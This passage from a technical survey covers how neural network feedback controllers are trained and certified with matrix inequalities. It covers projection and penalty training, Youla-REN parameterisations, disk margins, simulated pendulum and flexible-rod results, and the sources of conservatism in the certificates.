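NC = ΛDkvy CpyR + ΛCkv Vᵀ
D̂kvy = ΛDkvy, D̂kvw = ΛDkvw.

The matrix inequality is linear in these five variables together with S, R, Λ and Dkuw. For example, with N₁₁ to N₂₂ as the four blocks of NA, the storage term contains

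YᵀPAY = [ApR + BpuN₂₁  Ap + BpuN₂₂Cpy; N₁₁  SAp + N₁₂Cpy],

in which the solver's unknowns multiply only known plant matrices.

For the plant ẋ = x + u with y = x and a one-state controller without neurons, the stability condition in the new variables is

[2(R + N₂₁)  1 + N₂₂ + N₁₁; 1 + N₂₂ + N₁₁  2(S + N₁₂)] ≺ 0, [R 1; 1 S] ≻ 0.

The values R = 2, S = 1, N₁₁ = −1, N₁₂ = −2, N₂₁ = −4 and N₂₂ = 0 satisfy it, since the first matrix becomes [−4 0; 0 −2]. Recovering a controller requires U and V with UV = 1 − RS = −1. Choosing V = 1 and U = −1 gives Ak = −5, Bky = 2, Cku = −4 and Dkuy = 0, which is the first of the two controllers above, with the certificate P = [1 −1; −1 2]. Choosing V = −1 and U = 1 gives the second. The two controllers with the unstable average are the same point in the new variables, so averaging them there gives that point.

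By Theorem 4, for a fixed plant constraint and supply rate, a controller of the plant's order with a certificate P ≻ 0, Λ ≻ 0 exists if and only if the new variables satisfy the transformed inequality with S, R and Λ positive definite and

[R I; I S] ≻ 0.

The proof also shows how to recover the controller:

1. Factor I − RS into VUᵀ, for instance with a singular value decomposition. The condition on [R I; I S] makes I − RS invertible, so U and V are invertible too.
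2. Compute P = [I S; 0 Uᵀ]Y⁻¹.
3. Multiply D̂kvy and D̂kvw by Λ⁻¹ to get Dkvy and Dkvw.
4. Solve the definition of NA for Ak, Bky, Cku and Dkuy, that of NB for Bkw, and that of NC for Ckv.

### What the engineer still has to fix

After the change of variables, the engineer still has to fix the blocks Mvv and Mvw of the plant constraint and the blocks Xde and Xee of the supply rate in advance, because they multiply the new variables. The solver can choose Xdd, which is γ²I for the gain supply rate, so a single SDP can minimise γ and design the controller. The solver can also choose Mww, provided that the uncertainty block still satisfies the resulting constraint.

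Fixing Mvv is restrictive. For a norm bound, Mvv = λδ²I, so fixing Mvv also fixes the plant multiplier λ, and a poor value of λ can make the test fail, as in the one-neuron example. In 2022, Junnarkar and colleagues instead alternated between projecting the controller with the plant multipliers fixed and choosing new multipliers with the controller fixed. Each step is a convex problem, but the alternation can stop at a controller and multipliers that are not the best pair.

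The other restriction is that the controller must have as many states as the plant. When the uncertainty needs a dynamic IQC, the filter's states count as plant states, so a finer description of the uncertainty requires a controller with more states. For the lagging actuator, the plant and the filter have one state each, so the controller needs two.

### The training loop

Theorem 4 alone can produce a certified controller, but it does not ensure that the controller is good in any other respect. To improve the controller, Junnarkar and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights over many trial runs to increase a score called the reward. The reward is an integral of a function r(x, u), averaged over random initial states and disturbances. The function r can have any form, whereas the supply rate must be quadratic. Training treats dissipativity as a hard constraint and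 uses the reward to choose among the controllers that satisfy it.

The trial runs can use a different model from the one in the certificate. For the rod on a cart, they simulate the flexible rod, while the matrix inequality uses the rigid design model.

Each iteration has up to four steps:

1. A reinforcement learning step changes the weights from θ to θ′.
2. With θ′ fixed, a solver searches for P and Λ that certify it. If it finds them, θ′ stands and the iteration ends.
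3. If it doesn't, the algorithm computes the new variables from θ′ and the most recent P and Λ, moves them to a nearby point that satisfies the conditions of Theorem 4, and reads off a new P and Λ from that point.
4. With the new P and Λ fixed, the algorithm replaces θ′ with the nearest weights that satisfy the inequality.

Step 3 already determines a certified controller through the recovery procedure. Step 4 is still useful because a point that is close in the new variables can be far away in the original weights. In the one-state example, N₁₁ contains the term U·Ak·V, and UV = 1 − RS. A change of 0.01 in N₁₁, with the other variables held constant, changes Ak by 0.01 if RS = 2 and by 10 if RS = 1.001. A projection in the new variables alone could therefore undo much of what the reinforcement learning step achieved.

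Once P and Λ are fixed, their products with the weights are linear, so step 4 is a convex problem in the original weights. It always has a solution, because the controller that the recovery procedure would give satisfies its constraints. The weights that step 4 returns are therefore at least as close to θ′ as that controller's. Step 3 is still necessary to update P and Λ as the controller changes. Otherwise, training could only search the convex set of weights that one P and one Λ can certify.

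The exact nearest point in step 3 usually lies on the boundary of the feasible set, where I − RS can be almost singular. The algorithm therefore solves the projection twice. The first solve finds the smallest possible distance. The second allows a distance up to β times as large, where β is called the backoff factor, and maximizes the smallest eigenvalue of [R I; I S]. This keeps both I − RS and the P used in step 4 well conditioned. For the rod, Junnarkar and colleagues use β = 1.05, which allows a point up to 5% farther away than the nearest one. They also replace the off-diagonal blocks I of the matrix in the condition with a multiple tI. For the pendulum they use t = 1.5, which would force RS above 2.25 if there were only one state.

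Training can start from arbitrary weights, but in both test cases it starts from a certified LTI controller. To find one, Junnarkar and colleagues set all weights to zero and project onto the certified controllers that have no active neurons. They can also add the strict well-posedness condition to both projections. In the new variables, this condition is the linear inequality D̂kvw + D̂kvwᵀ − 2Λ ≺ 0. Since Λ is diagonal, any entry that is zero in Dkvw is also zero in D̂kvw, so an engineer can impose a layered structure on the network by fixing entries of D̂kvw at zero.

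Solving SDPs at every iteration is slow, so the algorithm may skip steps 2 to 4 in some iterations. The weights are then uncertified until the next check, so the last iteration before deployment must include these steps.

In 2022 Junnarkar and colleagues trained the new variables directly. They passed the gradient of the reward through the recovery formulas and projected only in the new variables at each iteration. The 2024 algorithm varied less between training runs than this approach and had fewer sudden drops in reward. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the projection in the original weights.

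### A penalty instead of a projection

Training can avoid SDPs altogether if violating the inequality merely costs reward. Let E be the matrix that must be negative semidefinite. Junnarkar and colleagues add the term

κ · max(0, largest eigenvalue of E)

to the loss that training minimises, with a weight κ > 0. The storage matrix and the multipliers become trainable parameters alongside the controller's weights. Writing P as P̃ᵀP̃, with P̃ unrestricted, ensures P ⪰ 0 at every step.

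The penalty is zero exactly when the current P and multipliers certify the current controller. Training may not reach zero, because a small violation can raise the reward by more than it adds to the penalty. The trained controller therefore has no guarantee until someone checks it. If the penalty is still positive at the end, the check should include a new search for P and Λ, as in step 2, since another certificate may exist.

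A small weight κ leaves the constraint violated, but a large one can keep the controller near its starting point. Junnarkar and colleagues tried several values and kept the smallest for which the final controllers passed the check, so finding a certified controller took several complete training runs.

### Networks that are certified for every weight setting

A third approach builds the guarantee into the formula that turns parameters into a controller. As a small example, the single ReLU neuron w = max(0, aw + b) is well-posed if a < 1, and writing a = 1 − e^θ makes this true for every real θ. Training can then change θ with no projection or penalty.

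*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for whole control loops. The method starts with an observer, which is a model that runs alongside the plant and predicts its measurements, and a base controller that already stabilises the plant. The trained network Q receives only the prediction error ỹ and adds its output ũ to the base controller's command. This arrangement is called a Youla parameterisation, after a 1970s result for linear controllers. Q is a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which has the same form as a discrete-time RINN with added biases, and the resulting controller is called a Youla-REN. A smooth formula maps every parameter vector to a stable REN.

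For an LTI plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + d₁(k) with measurement y = Cx + d₂, the equations are

x̂(k+1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k) + Lỹ(k), ỹ = y − Cx̂, u = −Kx̂ + Q(ỹ),

where x̂ is the observer's estimate of the state, and K and L are fixed matrices. Subtracting the estimate from the true state gives the estimation error x̃ = x − x̂, which satisfies

x̃(k+1) = (A − LC)x̃(k) + d₁(k) − Ld₂(k).

The control input cancels, so Q's output cannot affect its input ỹ. Q therefore creates no new feedback loop and cannot destabilise the plant as long as Q itself is stable.

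For LTI plants, the construction also includes every suitable controller. Barbara and colleagues restate their earlier theorem that it yields every closed loop that is contracting and Lipschitz, and no others. Contracting means that any two trajectories with the same inputs converge exponentially, wherever they start. Lipschitz means that the size of the difference between two outputs is at most a constant times the size of the difference between their inputs, plus an allowance for different initial states. Because these properties concern differences between trajectories, they are stronger than stability and a finite L2 gain. But the theorem only ensures that some finite constant exists, and doesn't let the engineer prescribe a γ as the supply rate does.

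The Youla-REN also requires stronger assumptions about the plant. Junnarkar and colleagues need no stabilising controller to begin with, and their certificate includes the uncertainty block directly. In a Youla-REN, model errors bring back the feedback loop that the observer removed. If the real plant has A + θ in place of A, the term θx enters the equation for x̃, and x depends on Q's output. Barbara and colleagues then restrict Q further. In the simplest case, the product of the Lipschitz bounds of Q and of the map from ũ to ỹ must be less than 1.

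They apply this to a linearised cart with a pole whose mass lies between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. The base controller already had to stabilise the plant over this whole range, so they tuned its observer to do so. Filters between the observer and Q allow a higher gain at frequencies where the model error matters less. Feeding Q with ỹ instead of y also allows a larger gain. The gain from ũ to ỹ would be zero with a perfect model, and with a moderately wrong one it is still much smaller than the gain from ũ to y, so Q can be larger while the product of its gain and the gain from ũ to ỹ stays below 1.

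Nonlinear plants cause a similar difficulty even when the model is exact. Barbara and colleagues consider the plant x(k+1) = 0.5|x(k)| + u(k) + d(k), omitting the reference signal here, with an observer that copies the model and Q(ỹ) = min(2.5 − 5ỹ, 0). The base controller is zero because the plant is already stable. Under the constant disturbance d = 2, two runs from different initial states never converge to each other, although the plant, observer and Q are all contracting. The absolute value prevents the control input from cancelling in the error equation. The distance between the trajectories does stay within a bound that depends on the disturbance. The closed loop also keeps a finite gain, provided that the base controller gives one and that the observer is contracting, Lipschitz and exact without disturbances.

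### Deriving the controller from the plant's dissipativity

All of these methods train the controller and require the closed loop to have a certain property. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, instead train a storage function and a supply rate for the plant by itself, and a formula then gives the controller. Their plant has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, with f and g known and the whole state x measured. The supply rate depends on the control input instead of a disturbance:

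s(x, u) = xᵀF(x)x + 2xᵀG(x)u + uᵀH(x)u, with H(x) ≻ 0.

Neural networks represent V, F and G, and a single linear layer represents H. Suppose V is positive away from the origin and V̇ ≤ s(x, u) for every x and u. The controller only has to make s negative, and the input that makes it smallest is

u = −H(x)⁻¹G(x)ᵀx.

Completing the square shows that s then equals −xᵀ(GH⁻¹Gᵀ − F)x. If the matrix in brackets is positive definite, V decreases and the state returns to the origin.

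For example, the plant ẋ = x + u with V = 3x² has V̇ = 6x² + 6xu, which is at most s = 6x² + 6xu + u². Since F = 6, G = 3 and H = 1, the formula gives the controller from the earlier examples, u = −3x, which makes s = −3x². The same V and s are valid for every plant ẋ = ax + u with a ≤ 1, so this controller stabilises them all.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the controller is optimal for a certain cost over infinite time. In the example, this cost is the integral of 3x² + u². In general, the learned functions determine the cost. An additional training term pushes it towards one the engineer wants, but the controller is exactly optimal only for the learned cost.

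Training penalises violations of the conditions at sampled states. The dissipation inequality is quadratic in u, so it reduces to a matrix inequality at each x, and training doesn't need to sample inputs. A gradient search looks for states where the conditions fail and adds them to the training data. Finally, an SMT solver, which checks logical formulas over a continuous region, either confirms the conditions throughout a bounded set of states or returns another counterexample.

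This approach permits non-quadratic storage functions and needs no sector bound for the plant's nonlinearities. But its theorem covers stability and optimality, not a limit on the response to disturbances. The adversarial training method that Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak proposed in 2026 aims for such a limit. The controller also needs more information than a RINN. For the flexible rod on a cart, it receives all four state variables, including the bending of the rod. The solver checks the conditions only where each variable is within 0.1 of its equilibrium value.

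## How certified controllers performed in simulation

Junnarkar and colleagues tested the projection algorithm on the inverted pendulum and on the flexible rod on a cart. In both cases they compared the certified RINN with four other controllers:

- a certified LTI controller, trained with the same algorithm to meet the same requirement, but without neurons
- an unconstrained RINN of the same size
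- a feedforward network with two hidden layers of 19 neurons, also unconstrained
- a RINN trained with the penalty on the matrix inequality

Each controller was trained three times from different random seeds, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The simulations advance in short time steps, so the continuous-time guarantees do not strictly apply to them.

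### The pendulum

The pendulum's certificate had to prove stability, with the supply rate s = 0 and a sector bound on the sine that holds for angles within ±π. The reward at each step was −u²/200, where u is the torque, so training sought only to minimise torque. Each run lasted at most 201 steps of 0.01 s and started up to 108° from vertical, with an angular velocity of up to 2 rad/s. If the angle passed 180° or the angular velocity passed 8 rad/s, the run stopped and the remaining steps received zero reward.

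The highest reward for a step is zero, so letting the pendulum fall loses no reward. Without torque, a pendulum released at rest at 1 rad passes its lowest point after about 0.56 s, and the run ends with a perfect score. Both unconstrained networks learned to output zero and did not stabilise the pendulum.

The projection kept the certified RINN from doing the same. The certified RINN reached about a tenth of the certified LTI controller's cost, although both started at similar values. In a run from 1 rad at rest, it balanced the pendulum with less torque than the LTI controller but took longer, which the reward does not penalise. The RINN trained with the penalty did about as well early on, and its training was steadier towards the end. Junnarkar and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 0.1 after trying 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and the final controller passed the dissipativity check.

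The tenfold difference is between two trained controllers, which need not be the best of their kinds. A RINN with inactive neurons is an LTI controller, so the best certified RINN is at least as good as the best certified LTI controller with the same number of states. How much better it can be is a theoretical question, which *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) partly answers for a different plant, an unstable one with one state and hard actuator limits. The paper proves that, for this plant, an implicit network without memory achieves a strictly lower cost than any admissible linear controller of finite order.

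### Sensitivity to the settings

Junnarkar and colleagues also varied three settings of the pendulum experiment, one at a time. The nominal settings are 16 neurons, a projection at every iteration and t = 1.5. The table gives the certified RINN's cost over the last tenth of training, as a fraction of the maximum possible cost. Each figure summarises three seeds.

| Setting | Values tried | Mean cost for each value | Standard deviation for each value |
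|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 8, 16, 32 | 0.00, 0.05, 0.27 | 0.00, 0.04, 0.09 |
| Training iterations per projection | 1, 5, 20 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.23 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.15 |
| Conditioning parameter t | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 0.05, 0.03, 0.24 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.15 |

The nominal configuration appears once in every row, but its mean cost is 0.05 in the first row, 0.02 in the second and 0.03 in the third. Mean costs can therefore differ by about 0.03 with identical settings, and the table is not evidence for projecting at every iteration rather than every fifth, or for t = 1.5 over t = 1.0. The increases at 32 neurons, 20 iterations and t = 2.0 are much larger, but their size is uncertain because there are only three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

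The entry of 0.00 for eight neurons must be rounded, since no controller can balance the pendulum without torque. The rise in cost with the number of neurons is more surprising. A network with 32 neurons can reproduce any network with eight by leaving 24 inactive, and the smaller network's certificate carries over. The higher cost must therefore come from training, and Junnarkar and colleagues report unstable training at this size.

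### The flexible rod with a gain bound

For the rod on a cart, the requirement was a bound on the L2 gain from a disturbance force on the cart to the state of the rigid design model. Each training run lasted 2 s and had 2,000 steps of 0.001 s. The reward at each step was exp(−|xf|²) + exp(−u²), where xf contains the cart's position, the bending of the rod and the rates of change of both, so the maximum total reward was 4,000. The control force was limited to ±20 N during training. The final time simulations did not impose this limit, but the certified controllers stayed within it.

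The feedforward network achieved the highest reward, followed by the unconstrained RINN. The certified RINN's reward was close to the unconstrained RINN's and considerably higher than the certified LTI controller's. From 1 m off centre, the certified RINN used less force than the LTI controller and returned to the centre in a similar time. Neither unconstrained network stabilised the rod, because the reward strongly favours small forces. Junnarkar and colleagues suggest that the RINN achieved a lower reward than the feedforward network either because it is harder to train or because it has no biases. The certificate may therefore explain only part of the certified RINN's shortfall.

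The RINN trained with the penalty method earned only about a quarter of the certified RINN's reward. The penalty weight was 1, the smallest for which all three seeds passed the dissipativity check, and at this weight the parameters stayed close to those of the LTI controller from which training started. Smaller weights gave higher rewards, but the final controllers failed the check.

Junnarkar and colleagues give the gain bound as 0.99, but their printed supply matrix, 0.5[0.99 0; 0 −I], certifies a slightly looser one. The disturbance entry in the brackets is γ², so the certified gain is √0.99 ≈ 0.995. The difference is too small to matter in practice.

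### Whether the design model contains the flexible rod

The guarantee applies to the flexible rod only if the rod is in the set of plants the certificate covers. Let Gr and Gf be the transfer functions of the rigid and flexible models, which give the response of the measurement y to a sinusoidal force at each frequency. The design model covers every response of the form Gr(s) + Δ(s)/s with ‖Δ‖ ≤ 0.1. Junnarkar and colleagues plot the response magnitudes, and the magnitude of Gf lies between the bounds for this set.

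The printed parameters give a slightly different result. The flexible model lies in the envelope if ω|Gf − Gr| never exceeds 0.1 at any frequency ω. Its mass matrix contains a mass mr with no listed value. The entry in which it appears should be the total mass, so mr is presumably the 0.1 kg at the tip. The total is then M₁₁ = 1.2 kg, the entry that couples the cart to the bending is M₁₂ = 0.133 kg, and the damping coefficient is 0.9. Solving the two equations of motion gives a peak of

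M₁₂(M₁₁ − M₁₂) / (0.9 M₁₁²) ≈ 0.110.

This is about 10% too high. The rod's stiffness affects only the frequency of the peak, which is about 244 rad/s for steel. The excess spans only about 4 rad/s, so it would be hard to see in a plot over a wide frequency range. Repeating the design with a bound of 0.11 would remove the discrepancy.

Even with a sufficient bound, the certificate limits only how the position of the flexible rod's tip and the velocity of the centre of mass respond. It does not separately limit the bending of the rod or the position of the cart. This is because the envelope compares responses from force to measurement, whereas e is the state of the rigid model. When Δ represents the flexible rod, both models produce the same y, so the first component of e is the tip's position. The second component is the integral of the total force divided by the total mass, which is the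 velocity of the centre of mass. The certificate also assumes that the rod starts straight and at rest, but the training runs started with the tip displaced by up to 0.44 m relative to the cart.

### A disk margin in place of the gain bound

In their paper on stability margins, Junnarkar and colleagues trained controllers for the same rod with a requirement closer to engineering practice. Aviation regulators, for example, state robustness requirements as gain and phase margins. A gain margin is the factor by which the plant's response may grow or shrink before the loop becomes unstable, and a phase margin is how far the response's timing may shift before that happens, expressed as an angle.

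Both margins consider one kind of error at a time. The disk margin allows them together. Put a factor f in front of the plant, with f = 1 for a perfect model. For a sinusoidal signal, f is a complex number whose magnitude changes the amplitude and whose angle changes the phase. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, use the set

D(α, σ) = { (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ) : δ complex, |δ| < α }.

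The disk margin for a chosen skew σ is the largest α for which the loop is stable and well-posed for every f in this set. With σ = 0, the gain can rise or fall by the same factor.

In an example from Seiler and colleagues, the loop L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10) tolerates a gain increase by a factor of 3.6 or a phase shift of 29.1° when each occurs separately. But a gain increase of 23% together with a phase lag of 23°, represented by the single factor f = 1.128 − 0.483j, puts it on the verge of instability. Its disk margin is 0.46. Training a neural network controller is a computer-based optimisation over a rich class of controllers, and Seiler and colleagues warn that such optimisation can improve the two separate margins while making the loop less robust to combined gain and phase errors.

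For the rod, Junnarkar and colleagues required α = 0.353 with σ = 0. The real values of f then range from

γmin = (2 − 0.353)/(2 + 0.353) = 0.70 to γmax = 1/γmin = 1.43,

and 20 log₁₀(1.43) is about 3.1 dB. The guaranteed phase margin φ satisfies

cos φ = (1 + γmin γmax)/(γmin + γmax) = 2/2.13 = 0.94,

so φ is about 20°. At 5 rad/s, this corresponds to a delay of 0.07 s. Seiler and colleagues give ±6 dB and 45° as typical requirements, so the margin certified here is modest.

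The certificate applies to the rigid model, and the flexible rod falls outside its disk. With the masses above, the ratio Gf/Gr tends to about −0.13 at high frequencies, because a force on the cart at first moves the tip backwards, but every f in the disk has a positive real part. For a steel rod, the ratio leaves the disk at about 130 rad/s. The envelope in the gain experiment suits this kind of error better, because it allows a relative error of 0.12ω, which grows with frequency. The disk allows more error than the envelope only below about 3 rad/s.

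### What certification cost

The average rewards in the disk-margin experiment were about 3,000 for both unconstrained networks, 2,250 for the certified RINN and 1,500 for the certified LTI controller. Junnarkar and colleagues interpret this order as the usual trade-off between performance and robustness. On that reading, certification reduces a neural network's reward by a quarter, which is half the loss of the certified linear controller.

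The reward function makes this reading doubtful, because the certified LTI controller earned less than a controller that outputs zero force would earn from the force term alone. With zero force, that term gives exp(0) = 1 at every step, or 2,000 in total.

A controller can meet the disk margin requirement and still earn a higher reward. In the rigid model, the cart is just a mass, so if a certified loop is slowed down by a factor of ten, the cart follows the same path on a stretched time scale. The disk margin stays the same, but the accelerations and forces are a hundred times smaller. Slowing the loop further brings the forces during a two-second run as close to zero as desired. Some certified linear controllers therefore earn more than 2,000, but training did not find them, possibly because exp(−u²) is nearly flat for large forces. At 3 N it is about 0.0001, so a small change in the weights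 hardly alters the reward.

The gain bound unavoidably lowers the force term when the cart settles away from the centre. Under a constant disturbance d, the bound requires the cart to settle within 0.995|d| of the centre, where the controller's force must cancel d. The controller must therefore push back with at least about 1 N per metre of displacement once the cart has settled. At 1 m, this reduces the force term from 1 to at most 0.37 per step.

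The pendulum and gain-bound experiments do not directly measure how much certification reduces performance, because their unconstrained networks did not stabilise the plant. A reward that penalised falling, or a longer run for the rod, could have produced an uncertified network that did. The results do support the narrower conclusion that, with the same requirement and training method, the certified RINN performed better than the certified LTI controller in all three experiments.

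### Larger plants and hardware

The simulated plants have at most four states, and the design models have two. Computation is one obstacle to larger systems. Junnarkar and colleagues estimate that the computation for each projection grows with the sixth power of the combined number of plant states and neurons. That number is 18 in these experiments, and raising it to 100 would multiply the computation by about 29,000. Junnarkar and colleagues again used a simulated pendulum to test their 2026 method with adversarial training. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) applies a related method, which trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function, to a simulated quadrotor and checks the estimated stability region empirically.

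The closest hardware test uses another type of proof. In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) worked with a 14 cm robot that balances on two wheels. Their model predictive controller, which repeatedly optimises a sequence of future inputs, was too slow for the robot's small computer, so they trained a ReLU network to imitate it and then certified the trained network.

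The proof describes each neuron exactly, using the conditions w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0, instead of a sector bound. This requires searching over polynomials that a solver can write as sums of squares, instead of using a single quadratic form. On the robot, the network outperformed a standard linear controller both at holding a position and at following a reference. The certificate establishes local stability for a linear discrete-time model that leaves out the play in the gears, and it does not bound the response to disturbances.

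## Why a good controller can fail the test

The matrix inequality is only a sufficient condition, so a controller can meet its requirement and still have no certificate. Conservatism is the gap between what is true of a loop and what the test can prove. It can come from using constraints that admit more blocks than the real ones, requiring a single quadratic storage function for every plant in the set, or fixing the plant multipliers before the design. Each source has its own remedy, so it helps to identify which one is causing the failure.

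### Two neurons that cancel

Take the earlier plant ẋ = x + u + wp + d, with |wp| ≤ 0.5|x| and e = x, and give it the controller

u = −3x + φ(x) − φ(x),

where φ is tanh or ReLU. The two neurons cancel, so the loop is ẋ = −2x + wp + d. The worst uncertainty is wp = 0.5x, and the true worst-case gain is 1/1.5 = 2/3.

The test treats the neurons' outputs as two signals, w₁ and w₂, each with its own sector constraint. At x = 1, these constraints permit w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The certificate must therefore also cover the loop ẋ = −2x + 0.5x + x + d = −0.5x + d, whose gain is 2. With V = px², the condition is

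1 − 4p + (λ/4 + p²/λ) + (p + Λ₁)²/(2Λ₁) + (p − Λ₂)²/(2Λ₂) + p²/γ² ≤ 0.

With the best multipliers, λ = 2p and Λ₁ = Λ₂ = p, the condition reduces to 1 − p + p²/γ² ≤ 0. The smallest certified γ is 2, three times the true gain.

Larger output weights widen the gap between the true gain and the certified gain. If both neurons have an output weight of k instead of 1, the true gain is still 2/3, but the certified gain is 1/(1.5 − k). When k is 1.5 or more, no certificate exists, even though the controller still computes exactly −3x.

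The sector constraints omit the fact that both neurons apply the same function. The slope inequality from the well-posedness proof can express this fact, because it also holds between two neurons with the same activation function:

(w₁ − w₂)(v₁ − v₂ − w₁ + w₂) ≥ 0.

Here v₁ = v₂ = x, so the constraint is −(w₁ − w₂)² ≥ 0, which implies w₁ = w₂. If the constraint has multiplier η ≥ 1 in the test, the best sector multipliers are zero and the smallest certified γ satisfies 1/γ² = 9/4 − 1/η.

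| Multiplier η of the slope constraint | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified gain | 2 | 0.894 | 0.682 | 0.668 |

The bound approaches 2/3 as η grows but doesn't reach it for any finite η. Exact duplicates are unlikely in a trained network, but neurons with similar inputs and opposite-sign output weights cause a milder form of the same loss.

### One storage function for every plant

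A mass on a damped spring has the equation of motion ẍ + ẋ + kx = 0, where the stiffness k is constant but could be anything from 1 to 9. The mass comes to rest for every such k. The energy ½ẋ² + ½kx² proves this, since it falls at the rate ẋ². But this storage function depends on k, so P is different for each stiffness.

The test needs a single P that works for every value of the stiffness k, and none exists. Such a P would prove the system stable even if k changed over time, because V would fall at every moment whatever the current value of k. But a changing k can destabilise this system. If k is 9 whenever the mass moves towards the centre and 1 whenever it moves away, solving the equation piece by piece shows that each swing is 22% larger than the one before.

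The engineer can let P depend on the uncertain parameter, or use the filtered constraints that encode a block's linearity and time invariance. With a filter, V also depends on the filter's state, which evolves differently for each plant, so the same P can give a different function of the plant's own state for each one. If the stiffness really can change that fast, the test correctly rejects the system.

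### A multiplier fixed in advance

When Junnarkar and colleagues design a controller with their LMI, they must fix the plant multiplier λ. The loss is easy to compute for the controller u = −3x on the same uncertain plant. With λ fixed and p free, the smallest certified gain satisfies

1/γ² = 16/(4 + λ) − 1/λ.

| Fixed plant multiplier λ | 0.25 | 4/3 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified gain | none | 0.667 | 0.796 | 1.27 |

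The controller and the set of plants are the same in every column. Suppose the requirement is a gain of at most 0.75 and the engineer has chosen λ = 5. The test accepts a controller u = −ax only if a is at least about 3.11, although a = 2.84 would meet the requirement. Training would therefore reject u = −3x, which meets the requirement, or push it towards stronger feedback.

This loss is the easiest to reduce. After training, the controller's weights are constants, so the solver can compute λ along with P and Λ. This final check can prove a smaller gain than the one the controller was trained to meet. It cannot recover better controllers that training rejected, but the engineer can repeat the design for several values of λ.

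### Coarse and fine descriptions of a network

The simplest description of a network is a single number. In *Neural network controllers for uncertain linear systems*, Fabiani and Goulart (2022) train a ReLU network to imitate a traditional stabilising controller. Their stability conditions use the largest difference between the two controllers' outputs and the Lipschitz constant of that difference, which is the largest ratio of a change in the difference to the change in input that causes it. The plant may be any member of a polytope of linear systems.

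In the example, −3x is the traditional controller, and the neurons supply the difference between it and the neural network controller. A Lipschitz constant L means that the neurons together contribute at most L|x|. This bound limits only the size of their contribution, so it doesn't distinguish a neuron that pushes the state towards zero from one that pushes it away. For u = −3x − φ(x), L is 1 and the Lipschitz bound certifies a gain of 2, whereas the sector constraint gives the true value of 2/3.

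Bounds on the partial derivatives of the network's output preserve the sign of its response to each input. According to Junnarkar and colleagues, Jin and Lavaei used such bounds in 2020 to analyze the stability of uncertain plants controlled by a memoryless network that receives the full state. Bounding each derivative separately still loses the relationship between them. For example, the derivatives of φ(x₁ − x₂) always have equal size and opposite sign, but the separate ranges [0, 1] and [−1, 0] also allow a network that responds to x₁ alone.

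The table applies these descriptions to the two controllers, whose true worst-case gain is 2/3 in both cases.

| Description of the neurons | Certified gain, u = −3x + φ(x) − φ(x) | Certified gain, u = −3x − φ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound from the product of the weight matrices' norms | none | 2 |
| Lipschitz bound from an SDP with separate neurons | 2 | 2 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant | 0.667 | 2 |
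| Exact range of the derivative | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| One sector constraint per neuron | 2 | 0.667 |
| Sector constraints and the slope constraint between neurons | approaches 0.667 | 0.667 |

A more detailed description is therefore not always better. Junnarkar and colleagues call their sector constraints less conservative than Jin and Lavaei's derivative bounds, but for the cancelling pair, the exact range of the whole network's derivative gives a better result because it reflects cancellation that constraints on separate neurons miss.

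That constant is hard to compute. Fabiani and Goulart compute it exactly with mixed-integer optimisation, in which each ReLU neuron is either on or off. The number of on–off combinations doubles with every added neuron, and Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) note in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* that such problems quickly become intractable.

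Hashemi and colleagues use an LMI instead. They compare the network's outputs for two different inputs, and for each neuron they impose

(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0,

where α and β are the smallest and largest slopes that its activation function has on the region of interest. If a tanh neuron's input stays between −1 and 1, its slope lies between 0.42 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. A ReLU neuron whose input never changes sign there is simply linear. To find the ranges, they propagate bounds from layer to layer before they solve the SDP.

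The paper reports that its bounds on the Lipschitz constant are more accurate than those of existing methods and that its computation scales better. It also applies the LMI to a linear plant whose neural network controller imitates a model predictive controller. But the narrower slope bounds hold only on the chosen region, and the method still compares each neuron only with itself. It therefore narrows the gap between w₁ and w₂ for the cancelling pair but doesn't close it.

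### Linking neurons and moments in time

The slope constraint that solved the two-neuron example works for any two neurons with the same activation function. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds up these constraints for all pairs, together with the sector constraints. The sum has the form wᵀQ₀(v − w) ≥ 0, where Q₀ replaces the diagonal matrix Λ. The off-diagonal entries of Q₀ are at most zero, and every row and column has a nonnegative sum. Q₀ need not be symmetric, so for 16 neurons the solver can choose up to 256 numbers instead of 16. The paper cites an older theorem by Kulkarni and Safonov that no other quadratic constraint holds for all repeated functions that pass through zero with slopes between 0 and 1.

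The same constraint can link one neuron to itself at different times. A sector constraint alone allows a neuron to apply a different function at each time step, which no real neuron does. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore stack N time steps into one large step, so that one neuron over N steps counts as N neurons with the same activation function. This doesn't add any states.

Zames–Falb multipliers achieve a similar link with a filter that stores past inputs and outputs. In discrete time, the constraint is

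Σₖ w(k) Σᵢ mᵢ [v(k − i) − w(k − i)] ≥ 0,

where mᵢ ≤ 0 for every i other than zero, all the mᵢ together have a nonnegative sum, and signals outside the time window count as zero. With m₀ alone, this is the summed sector constraint. The other coefficients compare the neuron's output at one time with its input and output at another. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, write out the proof that the constraint holds up to every finite time, as the dissipativity argument requires.

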